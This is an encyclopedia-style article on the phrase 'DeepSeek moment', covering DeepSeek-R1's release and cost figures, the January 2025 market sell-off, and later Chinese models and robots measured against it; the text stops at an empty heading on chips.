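# "DeepSeek moment": the phrase for a sudden, cheap catch-up in technology

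## The release of DeepSeek-R1 and the origin of the phrase

A "DeepSeek moment" (Chinese: DeepSeek时刻) is an event in which a follower in some technology unexpectedly comes close to the leaders at much lower apparent cost. The phrase refers to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which on 20 January 2025 released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. A week later, investors sold technology shares so heavily that the chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company before it. In an early use of the phrase, Pajot (2025) wrote in *A "DeepSeek Moment"?*, a memo for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), that the American leaders of the AI industry were going through a "DeepSeek moment" rather than a "Sputnik moment". Writers have since applied the phrase to other AI models, robots, chips and whole industries, and some of them drop the surprise or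 the low cost from its meaning.

### DeepSeek, V3 and R1

Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. The company had only about 150 employees, and most of its top researchers had come straight from Chinese universities, but it did not lack money. High-Flyer, which uses AI to trade, had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their sale to China, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Liang told the Chinese news site 36Kr that limited access to the best chips held the company back, not fundraising, according to *What is China’s DeepSeek and why is it freaking out* (Rai and Purnell, 2025).

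In late December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary language model, which starts answering straight away. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) are in many small sub-networks called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a routing step picks the few experts that score highest. V3 uses only 37 billion parameters per token, so it needs far less computing than its size suggests. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) reported scores comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Patel and colleagues pointed out that GPT-4o was already seven months old by then, a long time in this field.

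R1 followed on 20 January. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before answering. OpenAI had announced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek's app showed users all of the steps, while OpenAI showed only a summary.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company trained the base version of V3 on problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt earned a reward for a correct result and for the right format. Training then made attempts with above-average rewards for the group more likely in future and the others less likely. The researchers showed this first version, R1-Zero, no worked examples by humans, and its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.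 Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese halfway through. For R1 proper, the team added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and several further rounds of tuning.

Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, stressed in an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters* (2025), that the models can run on a machine with no internet connection, so that no data goes to China or anywhere else. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which puts no limits on commercial use. Because DeepSeek did not release its training data, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes the models as open-weight but not truly open source.

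### The $5.6 million

The $5.576 million figure that made R1 famous is the cost of training V3, as calculated in the V3 report. Training on each trillion tokens of text took 180,000 GPU-hours on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip with slower connections, made for the Chinese market. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Training it to handle longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and the final tuning took 5,000. The total is 2.788 million GPU-hours, at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

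The figure is a final-run cost, meaning what the computing for the one successful training run would have cost a company that rented the chips at two dollars an hour each. DeepSeek did not pay this amount, because it mostly runs its own data centres. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states directly below the figure that it excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the hardware.

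The $5.6 million figure leaves out large costs. Patel and colleagues compared the $6 million headline to treating one line of a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. One of DeepSeek's main inventions, a method that reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long conversation, took a team several months to develop, and the figure excludes that work. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, and they estimated the total cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion. These are an outside firm's estimates of a secretive company's holdings, and High-Flyer used some of the same chips, so they are reliable only to an order of magnitude. But even if they are several times too high, the hardware cost far exceeds $5.6 million.

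Much of the public discussion then compared this narrow figure with the total capital spending of Meta and Microsoft, which had each committed $65 billion or more for the year. DeepSeek's success made such sums look foolish, but they pay for buildings and chips that will train many models and also answer users' questions for years. Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, an analysis from Stanford University, called the comparison neither fair nor direct. A fairer comparison is between the costs of individual training runs. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars, so V3 was cheaper by a factor of perhaps two to eighteen. That is a real achievement, but far smaller than the factor of ten thousand implied by the comparison with capital spending.

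Timing also made DeepSeek's costs look more impressive. Fang Yue, a professor at the China Europe International Business School (CEIBS) in Shanghai, warned in CEIBS's *DeepSeek R1,中国AI的“ChatGPT时刻”?* that training costs fall steeply every year, so it is not quite reasonable to compare a newcomer's costs with what the pioneers spent on finding a workable approach.

In January 2025, DeepSeek had not published the cost of training R1. Many people used V3's figure for it, and Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* complained that public discussion kept confusing the two phases of training. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had withheld the cost because the true amount of computing would have shown that it owned more chips than it had suggested.

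DeepSeek disclosed what R1's training cost in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. According to its supplement, DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for another 80 hours to train R1, and spent 5,000 GPU-hours on preparing data. That is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. If the list is complete, the suspicion about a large hidden training run was wrong, and turning V3 into a reasoning model cost about a twentieth as much as training V3. Base model and reasoning training together come to roughly $5.9 million, which still leaves out everything the V3 figure excluded.

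Some editors then repeated January's mistake on a smaller scale. The subheadline of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gave the cost of making the firm's model as $300,000, but according to the article itself, this was on top of about $6 million for the base model.

### The week of 27 January 2025

Markets hardly moved for several days after R1's release, but the public was already downloading DeepSeek's app. By 25 January people had downloaded it 1.6 million times, and it ranked first in Apple's App Store in the United States, Britain, China, Australia, Canada and Singapore, according to data from the tracking firm App Figures cited by Rai and Purnell. It had overtaken ChatGPT on the American and Chinese charts, Semafor reported in *Chinese AI model shakes Big Tech* (2025).

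The selling began on Monday 27 January. Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost $589 billion in value, a record for a single day. Jiang, Cao and colleagues put the loss across technology stocks at nearly $1 trillion in *How AI start-up DeepSeek upended industry assumptions and changed China's narrative*. Power companies fell further than Nvidia. CEIBS lists drops of 21% for GE Vernova, which makes gas and wind turbines, and 28% for the electricity producer Vistra. These losses make it fairly clear that investors expected a good model to need fewer chips, fewer data centres and less electricity if it needed less computing than everyone had assumed. Meta, which buys Nvidia's chips and might now save money on them, ended the day higher.

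Nvidia's shares rose about 9% on Tuesday, making up a little under half of the loss, and recovered the rest within the year. Investors had partly accepted an older argument from economics, the Jevons paradox, which holds that when something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made this argument publicly.

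A year later, Sherwood News described reports that Meta's executives had feared DeepSeek's model would outperform their unfinished Llama 4, and had set off an internal race to add reasoning to it. Llama 4's launch still went badly. In January 2026, the technology writer Siegler called the episode "more of a hiccup" in *DeepSought*, though one that had taught the industry something.

The size of the fall is hard to explain by R1's price and quality alone. A month earlier, Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, that cost users less than R1 and beat it on the benchmarks Google chose to publish. Patel and colleagues noted that there were only three of these, so the evidence that Google's model was better is weak. Still, markets reacted to a cheap reasoning model only when it came from a little-known Chinese company, and surprise about who had made it became part of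 the new phrase's meaning.

### Sputnik, ChatGPT, DeepSeek

Before anyone spoke of a "DeepSeek moment", people used an existing phrase, "Sputnik moment". At 2.16pm California time on Sunday 26 January, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that "DeepSeek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment" (Booth and Milmo, *Into the deep*, 2025). By Monday morning the remark was in a *Fortune* headline, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025). The expression is less familiar to Chinese readers than to Americans. When Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai magazine, repeated it in February as 斯普特尼克时刻, the editors added a long note in brackets explaining what the Soviet Union had launched in 1957 and why it had frightened the West.

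Chinese commentators used other phrases. Feng Ji, the producer of the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, wrote on the social network Weibo that DeepSeek might be "a technology achievement that can change a nation's fortune", as translated in the Gulf News article *Chinese citizens hail DeepSeek’s feat, gloat about US chip curbs*. The title of the CEIBS article is a question about whether R1 was Chinese AI's "ChatGPT时刻" ("ChatGPT moment").

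The phrase "DeepSeek moment" appeared within days of the crash. The earliest dated example found so far is a French headline of 29 January 2025, which Pajot cites in a footnote. The headline, on Sylvie Kauffmann's column in *Le Monde*, predicted that the United States, unlike in 1957, would probably have no "moment DeepSeek". This is unlikely to be the phrase's origin. "X moment" is such an easy pattern to use that several people could have coined the phrase independently that week, and there is evidence that they did. In the Lex Fridman episode, Lambert remarks in passing that a training technique has been taking off "especially in this DeepSeek moment". The episode was recorded just before OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January, so his use is about as old as the one in *Le Monde*. In his introduction, online by 3 February, Fridman already treats the phrase as a fixed expression,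 saying that the "DeepSeek moment" is real and that people will still remember it in five years. No example of the Chinese form DeepSeek时刻 from January 2025 has been found.

The first users of the phrase meant different things by it. Kauffmann's headline uses it for an American awakening like the one that followed Sputnik, and expresses doubt that one will come. Lambert uses it for little more than the excitement at the time, and Fridman for the event itself. Kai-Fu Lee, who heads the Chinese AI company 01.AI, had said that China was still waiting for its ChatGPT moment. Nine months later, at a Beijing forum in late March, he said that it had arrived and called it China's "DeepSeek moment", as Liang and Li report in *China hits its 'ChatGPT moment' with DeepSeek, says 01.AI CEO Kai-Fu Lee*. Pajot's memo, published the same week, comes closest to the later meaning because it compares the new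 phrase with the Sputnik one and gives reasons for preferring the new one.

Sputnik 1 was the first artificial satellite, so the Soviet Union had done something the United States had never done. It alarmed the American public and their government. According to RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, President Eisenhower argued in 1958 that the gap, if it lasted, would threaten the country's leadership and security. Washington created NASA the same year. People who call something a Sputnik moment are therefore asking for a national effort, and usually for a lot of public money.

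R1 came close to a model that OpenAI had announced four months earlier, so unlike Sputnik it was not a first. *A Sputnik moment for AI?*, a column in the Oman Observer, traces all its basic methods to earlier work in the United States, which DeepSeek combined with better engineering. DeepSeek then published how it had done this, and Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy the improvements almost at once, which the United States could not do with Sputnik. A Sputnik-sized budget also seems an odd response to R1, since its release suggested that good models need less money. President Trump drew the same conclusion, calling DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry but also a positive development, because "instead of spending billions and billions, you'll spend less".

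Zakaria defends the Sputnik comparison in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, arguing that R1 was in some ways a much bigger deal than the satellite. Few people in 1957 believed that the Soviet economy was more advanced than the American one, he argued, but R1 came from a private company and upset the belief that money, chips and inventiveness would keep the United States well ahead. He is probably right about how deeply R1 surprised people. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, argues that the analogy reveals more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. Either way, "Sputnik moment" is a poor name for the episode, because R1 upset a belief about how long a lead lasts and how much it costs to close.

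A ChatGPT moment, by contrast, surprises the general public, who find that they can suddenly use a technology they had only heard about. They naturally respond by trying it and then building products on it. The description fits R1 rather well in mainland China, where people had limited access to foreign chatbots and many first encountered an AI this capable through DeepSeek. Fang added that two years of Chinese ChatGPT imitations had been somewhat disappointing. Calling R1 a ChatGPT moment would have made no sense in the United States, where people had been using ChatGPT since November 2022.

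"DeepSeek moment" fills a gap by naming an event in which a follower comes close to matching a field's leaders, at surprisingly low cost, in something they already know how to make. The surprise gives the leaders and their investors reason to reassess how much the lead is worth, and it encourages other followers to try the same. The leader need not be American and the product need not be a chatbot, so the phrase could be used more widely.

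DeepSeek's name received a kind of official recognition in China on 19 December 2025, when the organisers of 汉语盘点, an annual review of the Chinese language, announced 深度求索 as the domestic word of the year. The word is DeepSeek's Chinese name, roughly "to search deeply", and not the phrase DeepSeek时刻. The hosts were the National Language Resources Monitoring and Research Center, The Commercial Press and Xinhuanet, according to eHangzhou's *'Resilience,' DeepSeek selected as China's character and word of 2025* (2025). Their domestic character of the year was 韧, "resilience", and their international choices were "tax" and "geopolitics", which Zou (2025), in *Character, phrase of year underscore tech aspirations*, connects with American tariffs. Feng Ji's talk of the nation's fortune had also lasted. Xinmin Weekly (2026), reporting the choice in January, quoted people in the industry who thought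 that DeepSeek's effect on that fortune was still underestimated.

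## Later Chinese language models measured against R1

Somebody has asked whether almost every strong Chinese model since R1 was another DeepSeek moment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* (2026) lists ten candidates between R1 and July 2026, and in his view none of them fundamentally changed the situation. The table compares the most discussed of them, and K3 itself, with R1. DeepSeek made R1-0528 and V4, and the Kimi models come from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent.

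| Release | Unexpected? | Cheap? | Close to the frontier? | Open weights? | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (January 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Top of the app charts; Nvidia down 17% |
| R1-0528 (May 2025) | No | Yes | Somewhat behind | Yes | Very little; Nvidia up 4% |
| Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking (July and November 2025) | Partly, because of who made them | Yes | Yes, on some tests | Yes | Excitement among specialists; calm markets |
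| DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) | No | Yes | Some months behind | Yes | Subdued; some Chinese shares moved |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Disputed | Not very | Third on a leading index | Promised by 27 July | Overloaded servers; chip and Chinese AI shares fell |

### R1-0528 and the causes of the January shock

On 28 May 2025 DeepSeek released R1-0528, an improved version of R1. In *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison called it a major step up from the January model. In Epoch AI's tests, it scored 66% on a set of mock AIME problems, against 53% for the January model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, it scored 76% against 72%, a gain hardly larger than the margins of error. The best American models were still ahead, with 84% on each test.

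Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* (2025) records how little happened when DeepSeek released an even better model than R1. He searched the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* and found no article about the release. Nvidia's shares rose 4%. If a better model at a low price had caused the January panic, this release should have caused at least a little panic too.

Mowshowitz thinks R1 was impressive but not very surprising, and that it became a sensation because many things happened in the same few weeks. People compared the cost of V3's final training run with the entire budgets of American companies. DeepSeek also released a free, cleanly designed app that showed the model's reasoning, which the company had no reason to hide because it was a fast follower. Nobody can tell in a few days how good a model is, and R1's unfamiliar style made it seem better than it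 was.

R1 also benefited from its timing. It came out just before several American releases, so people compared it with leading models that were about to be surpassed. Within two weeks it was clear that the American laboratories were still ahead. Training models to reason was so new that a little computing still produced large improvements. DeepSeek also released R1 as soon as it could, with little safety testing and known faults, which made the company look further along than it was.

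Mowshowitz writes that Chinese models had been much further behind, and many people assumed that a country catching up that fast would soon lead. He says admirers of China and American hawks both wanted to hear that it had caught up, and the hawks could use the story to call for action. Advocates of open models had their own reasons to spread it. He argues that investors misread all of this and forgot that anyone who wants to run R1 has to buy chips. He adds, without giving evidence, that insider trading ahead of Trump's policy announcements may explain some of the selling.

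R1-0528 is a useful check on this list because it was a better model than R1 and little else had changed. It came from the same company, with open weights, a free app and a low price, and there was still an audience for a catch-up story. It did not cause a shock, so quality, openness and a willing audience are not enough to cause one, even together.

The comparison shows little else, because the other causes all disappeared at the same time. There was no new cost figure to misread. American companies had started to show their models' reasoning, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were already out, and DeepSeek was already well known. Any one of these could explain the difference in reaction. DeepSeek had also described the release as a "minor trial upgrade", and journalists might have paid more attention to the same model if it had been called R2.

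The rise in Nvidia's shares is weaker evidence than the essayist Gwern, whom Mowshowitz quotes, took it to be. Gwern thought it refuted the idea that R1 alone had caused the January crash. Nvidia published its quarterly results on the same day as the release, and these are more likely to explain the rise than a chatbot update. Investors who had decided since January that cheap models don't reduce demand for chips also had no reason to sell again, whatever had made them sell in January.

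### Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025. Nathan Lambert had been one of the first to use the phrase, in a passing remark in January. In *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*, he used it deliberately, arguing that K2 was "another DeepSeek moment" because much of the Western world, including people who thought they were up to date, would have to change its expectations. He wrote that DeepSeek was clearly not the only Chinese laboratory that could produce such a moment, that Chinese models were still approaching the frontier or had reached it, and that the West was falling further behind in open models. The best American open model he could name was, "maybe", one of Meta's Llama 4 models.

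K2 is a mixture-of-experts model like V3, with a trillion parameters in total, about 50% more than V3. It uses only 32 billion of them per token, against V3's 37 billion, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, against 14.8 trillion for V3. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by tokens, so K2 needed about 10% less than V3. It still clearly beat V3 on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Lambert concluded that limits on computing would slow Chinese companies but not stop them.

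Lambert expected a much slower reaction than in January. R1 had been the first model to show its reasoning to users, which attracted people from far outside the field, whereas K2 answers without long reasoning. The public had also already learned from V3 that the final training run of a leading model is cheap, so another low cost figure would impress fewer people. Both reasons match items on Mowshowitz's list. Lambert made this prediction within about a week of K2's release, and it came true.

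The label spread anyway. *Nature*'s news section headed its report *'Another DeepSeek moment'* (Gibney, 2025), using quotation marks to show that the phrase was someone else's. China's state news agency, Xinhua, attributed the phrase to *Nature* itself, reporting in *Chinese AI model Kimi K2 marks 'another DeepSeek moment'* (2025) that the prestigious journal had "hailed" K2 in those terms.

On the day K2 was released, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would delay its own open-weight model for more safety tests. Many observers took this as a reaction to K2, but somebody at OpenAI told Lambert that the rumour was very likely false.

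In November Moonshot followed with K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2. It beat GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on several measures, according to The Star's *Why new model of China's Moonshot AI stirs 'DeepSeek moment' debate* (2025). CNBC reported a training cost of $4.6 million, a million less than the famous figure for V3. TMTPost's *China's Moonshot AI Unveils Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, asked on X whether this was another DeepSeek moment. He meant open models overtaking closed ones, which is narrower than Lambert's use and doesn't involve cost.

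On paper, K2 Thinking was at least as good a candidate for a "DeepSeek moment" as R1. It ranked second to GPT-5.1 on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. It was open, and few people outside the field had heard of the company that made it. Yet the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2025) wrote in *Are DeepSeek moments now the new normal?* that markets "barely batted an eye". She asked whether matching the best in AI on a very small budget had stopped being a shock.

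Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics whom she quotes, thought investors had quickly accepted that Chinese laboratories could match frontier models at lower cost. That is plausible, but by November investors had also watched American companies buy more chips after R1 than before. They may have stopped caring whether Chinese models were good because it no longer affected Nvidia's sales. Either belief would have kept them from selling, so their calm response to K2 Thinking does not show which one they held.

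### DeepSeek V4

Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that a disappointing next full model from DeepSeek would be strong evidence that the January panic had been an overreaction. Eleven months later, on 24 April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of that model, V4, in two sizes, both under the MIT licence, and it released a finished version of the larger one on 13 August, according to SemiAnalysis. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Willison described V4 in the title of his post as "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price".

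V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens at launch, when OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25, as Gordon (2026) reports in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*. By July DeepSeek had cut the price to $0.87. The company wrote in its technical report that V4 trailed the best closed models by three to six months. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, estimated the gap at eight months.

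American technology shares hardly responded to V4. On the following Monday, the chipmaker-heavy stock markets of South Korea and Taiwan reached record highs. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that V4 had followed "a rather predictable path" and that share prices already reflected new competitors (Deccan Herald, 2026). Other analysts in the same report blamed the January 2025 shock on high valuations, a belief that a few companies would stay dominant, and the arrival of an unknown start-up. Of these, only the high valuations could still have applied by April 2026, and even those had started to reflect competition.

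Some Chinese shares did move. SMIC, which makes the Huawei processors that V4 can run on, rose 10% in Hong Kong. MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas, two rival model developers, each fell more than 9%. Investors evidently thought V4 mattered, but mostly for Chinese companies.

V4 met most of the conditions for a DeepSeek moment because it was cheap, open and fairly close to the leading models. But after a year of waiting it surprised nobody, so it does not qualify if the definition requires surprise. It also did not stand out in China as R1 had. Artificial Analysis ranked it among the leading open-weight models, but not clearly above the others.

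### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, came closer than any earlier release to repeating the DeepSeek moment of January 2025. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3 and more than any earlier open-weight model. The model activates 16 of its 896 experts at a time, from which Mowshowitz estimates about 50 billion active parameters. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July.

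K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's independent index, behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and ahead of every other open model, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. It ranked first for website code on Arena, where people vote on the output of competing models. Moonshot's announcement conceded that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall, and that there was "a noticeable gap in user experience", which Ji and Pedone quote in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

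Some journalists were less careful. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) began "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone", mainly on the strength of Arena's rankings. Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* put the remaining gap at "a matter of weeks". But a vote on how a web page looks tests only a small part of what a model can do, and the Axios article also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building newer systems that might restore some of the lead. K3 was also clearly weaker than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in early April and shared with selected organisations, so comparisons of only the models on public sale leave that lead out.

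Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, had a different objection. He thought K3 was a very good model but not a second R1, because it was "roughly where I would expect on the curve rather than an unexpected leap". A preliminary score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, supports his view. K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. The score was unofficial, but it is better evidence of whether K3 was a leap than any single ranking.

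Whether K3 was unexpected therefore depends on whose expectations count. Gordon (2026) reports in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model this close to the best American ones for another six months, and that Elon Musk had suggested the first quarter of 2027. So K3 was on the trend line but came earlier than two people who run AI companies had expected. R1 may also fail Mollick's test, if Mowshowitz is right that it was not very surprising to people who had followed the field closely. Newspapers and investors mostly do not follow trend lines, and Mollick predicted that they would treat K3 as a DeepSeek moment anyway.

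K3's price is a better reason to withhold the label. K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. K2 had cost $0.60 and $2.50 a year earlier, according to Mowshowitz's post on K2's launch, so Moonshot had raised its input price fivefold and its output price sixfold. K3's output price is about seventeen times that of V4-Pro in the same month. Averaged over a typical mix of input and output, K3 was the most expensive Chinese model yet, according to The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment*, which still used the label in its headline.

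K3 is still cheaper per token than its American rivals. Fable 5 costs $50 for the same amount of output, and Axios put K3's price 40% below that of Claude Opus 4.8. But K3 tends to use many tokens, which raises the cost of each task. The Korea Times' *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (2026) reports that the bank Nomura, using Artificial Analysis's data, estimated an average of $0.94 per task, close to the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol. On one word-puzzle test, K3 cost more to run than Fable 5. Downloading the weights doesn't make K3 cheap to run either, because a model this large needs racks of Nvidia's newest chips at $4 million to $6 million per rack, as the analyst Max Weinbach told Ji and Pedone.

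R1 had become famous because a small company had avoided huge spending, whereas K3 was a huge model sold at a fairly high price. Some observers saw this as K3's achievement. An expert on Chinese AI quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) called it a risky attempt to lose the "old stereotype of Chinese models as a cheap alternative". Goldman Sachs likewise thought the company could now charge for near-frontier quality. People who called K3 a DeepSeek moment were therefore using the phrase mostly to mean catching up, rather than doing so at low cost.

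Markets did fall this time. On Friday 17 July the Nasdaq Composite lost 1.4%. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, fell 7% although it had just reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9%. Nvidia was down only 1.2% in the early afternoon, a small fraction of its loss in January 2025. Meta, which had gained on the day of the R1 crash, was down more than 2.4%.

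It is hard to say how much of this K3 caused, though it probably made a bad week worse. Gordon notes that chip shares were falling before the announcement. A Chinese analysis, TMTPost's *Kimi K3 时刻* (2026), also lists an interest rate rise in South Korea and geopolitical tensions that pushed investors to cut their borrowing. (The title, which means "the Kimi K3 moment", already replaces DeepSeek's name with the new model's.)

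The clearest reaction was again in Hong Kong, where shares in Z.ai, listed as Knowledge Atlas, fell almost 30% in a day. Z.ai had released a competing model a month earlier. Goldman Sachs attributed the fall to doubts about prices and about how long any Chinese company could stay ahead of the others. Shares in such companies are new and volatile, and Z.ai's had risen several hundred per cent since January. Even so, Chinese competitors lost the most when V4 and K3 came out, whereas American chip and power companies had lost the most in January 2025.

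Sunil Tirumalai, a strategist at the Swiss bank UBS, asked in a note to clients what would happen "if Chinese AI models become much better – and much cheaper". K3 was much better than its predecessors, but given Nomura's estimate, it does not show what happens when models also become much cheaper. Tirumalai's answer amounts to the Jevons paradox, with the demand for computing expressed as the computing per task times the number of tasks. His example is mobile data, where each generation of networks made transmission cheaper and people responded by streaming video. The technology investor Gavin Baker concluded that competition from Chinese models would hurt the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic and leave more money for companies that make chips and run data centres, The Korea Times reports.

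Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions on Sunday 19 July because two days of demand had nearly used up its computing capacity, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (Liu and Zhang, 2026). This fits Tirumalai's argument, since a more efficient developer still needed more chips as soon as people wanted its model. But a start-up that can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips would run short in a busy week anyway, so the episode is weak evidence about demand for chips in the rest of the world.

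## The phrase applied to robots, chips and other industries

Within a few months of R1's release, writers were looking for the next DeepSeek moment in other industries. They mostly used the phrase to predict a breakthrough, or to ask whether a reported one was real.

### Humanoid robots

DeepSeek and Chinese robots became famous in the same week. Humanoid robots from Unitree, another Hangzhou company, danced at the Spring Festival Gala on 28 January 2025, the day after Nvidia's record loss. The television show had more than a billion viewers. A week later, The Star's *Battle of the bots* (2025) named DeepSeek and Unitree as the successes behind China's bid to lead in humanoid robots.

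Established outlets that have called any particular robot a DeepSeek moment are much harder to find. Two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, come closest. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025), in *Embodied AI*, write that the Chinese government's interest in AI-controlled machines took shape "after the DeepSeek moment", using the phrase only as a date. They think R1 probably convinced the Communist Party that Chinese AI was mature enough to move into factories. In March 2025 the robot maker UBTech was already using a model derived from R1 to run a team of humanoid robots at a car factory. About a year after R1's release, Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi described DeepSeek as a "warning shot" in *The next AI shock*, a column for the Washington Post, and forecast that intelligent robots would be China's next surprise.

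The best evidence for their forecast is price and volume. China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90% of the world's total, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. Unitree's G1 costs around €11,650, against roughly €25,800 for Tesla's Optimus and at least €120,000 for Boston Dynamics' Atlas. Chinese companies can build cheaply because the country's electric car industry already makes suitable batteries, sensors and other parts. But the G1 is cheap even by Chinese standards. EngineAI, a start-up in Shenzhen, charges $26,600 for the basic edition of its humanoid, and Matrix Robotics in Shanghai charges about $99,000 for its main model, Fortune (2026) reported in June.

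Price is probably not the main thing keeping Unitree's G1 out of factories. The Chinese broker Guotai Securities calculates that a humanoid pays for itself at 160,000 yuan, which is two years' wages for a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year. This assumes that the robot does a whole worker's job. UBTech's founder has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people, which would halve the break-even price to 80,000 yuan unless the robot works longer hours. The G1, at about 95,000 yuan, is already close to that. Yet SemiAnalysis, which is very optimistic about Unitree, estimated in June 2026 that little more than 250 of the company's robots were doing any kind of labour. Unitree has grown by selling to hobbyists and researchers.

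In August 2026 Unitree released a video of a new humanoid robot nicknamed "Superman". It jumps two metres from a standing start, about 30 centimetres above the human record, and runs at up to 12.66 metres per second, according to Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026). MERICS had warned earlier that such videos mislead, because the robots usually follow a prepared program or a human operator. Chinese humanoids still struggle to plug in a cable or insert a small part.

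These are mostly software problems, and China is still the follower in software. Google DeepMind invented the type of model that turns camera images and spoken instructions directly into movements, and Unitree trains its robots in a simulator from Nvidia. A cheap robot body is therefore an advantage but not a jump in capability. For a DeepSeek moment in robotics, a Chinese developer would have to produce a model that controls robots about as well as Google's does, for much less money. DeepSeek itself may try to do this. In August 2026 it invested 140.8 million yuan ($20.8 million) in Unitree's share offering and agreed to develop models for humanoids with the company, Baptista reported for Reuters.

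People in the industry talk about a "ChatGPT moment" instead. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's chief executive, said in 2025 that it would come within five years. In August 2026, the week Unitree's shares rose 460% on their first day of trading, Fortune (2026) reported that he still thought it was years away. By October he expected it in one to two years, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026). His predicted dates are unreliable, but "ChatGPT moment" is the better phrase, because a DeepSeek moment requires a competitor's product worth matching, and nobody yet sells a humanoid that is useful for general work.

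### Chips and chipmaking machines

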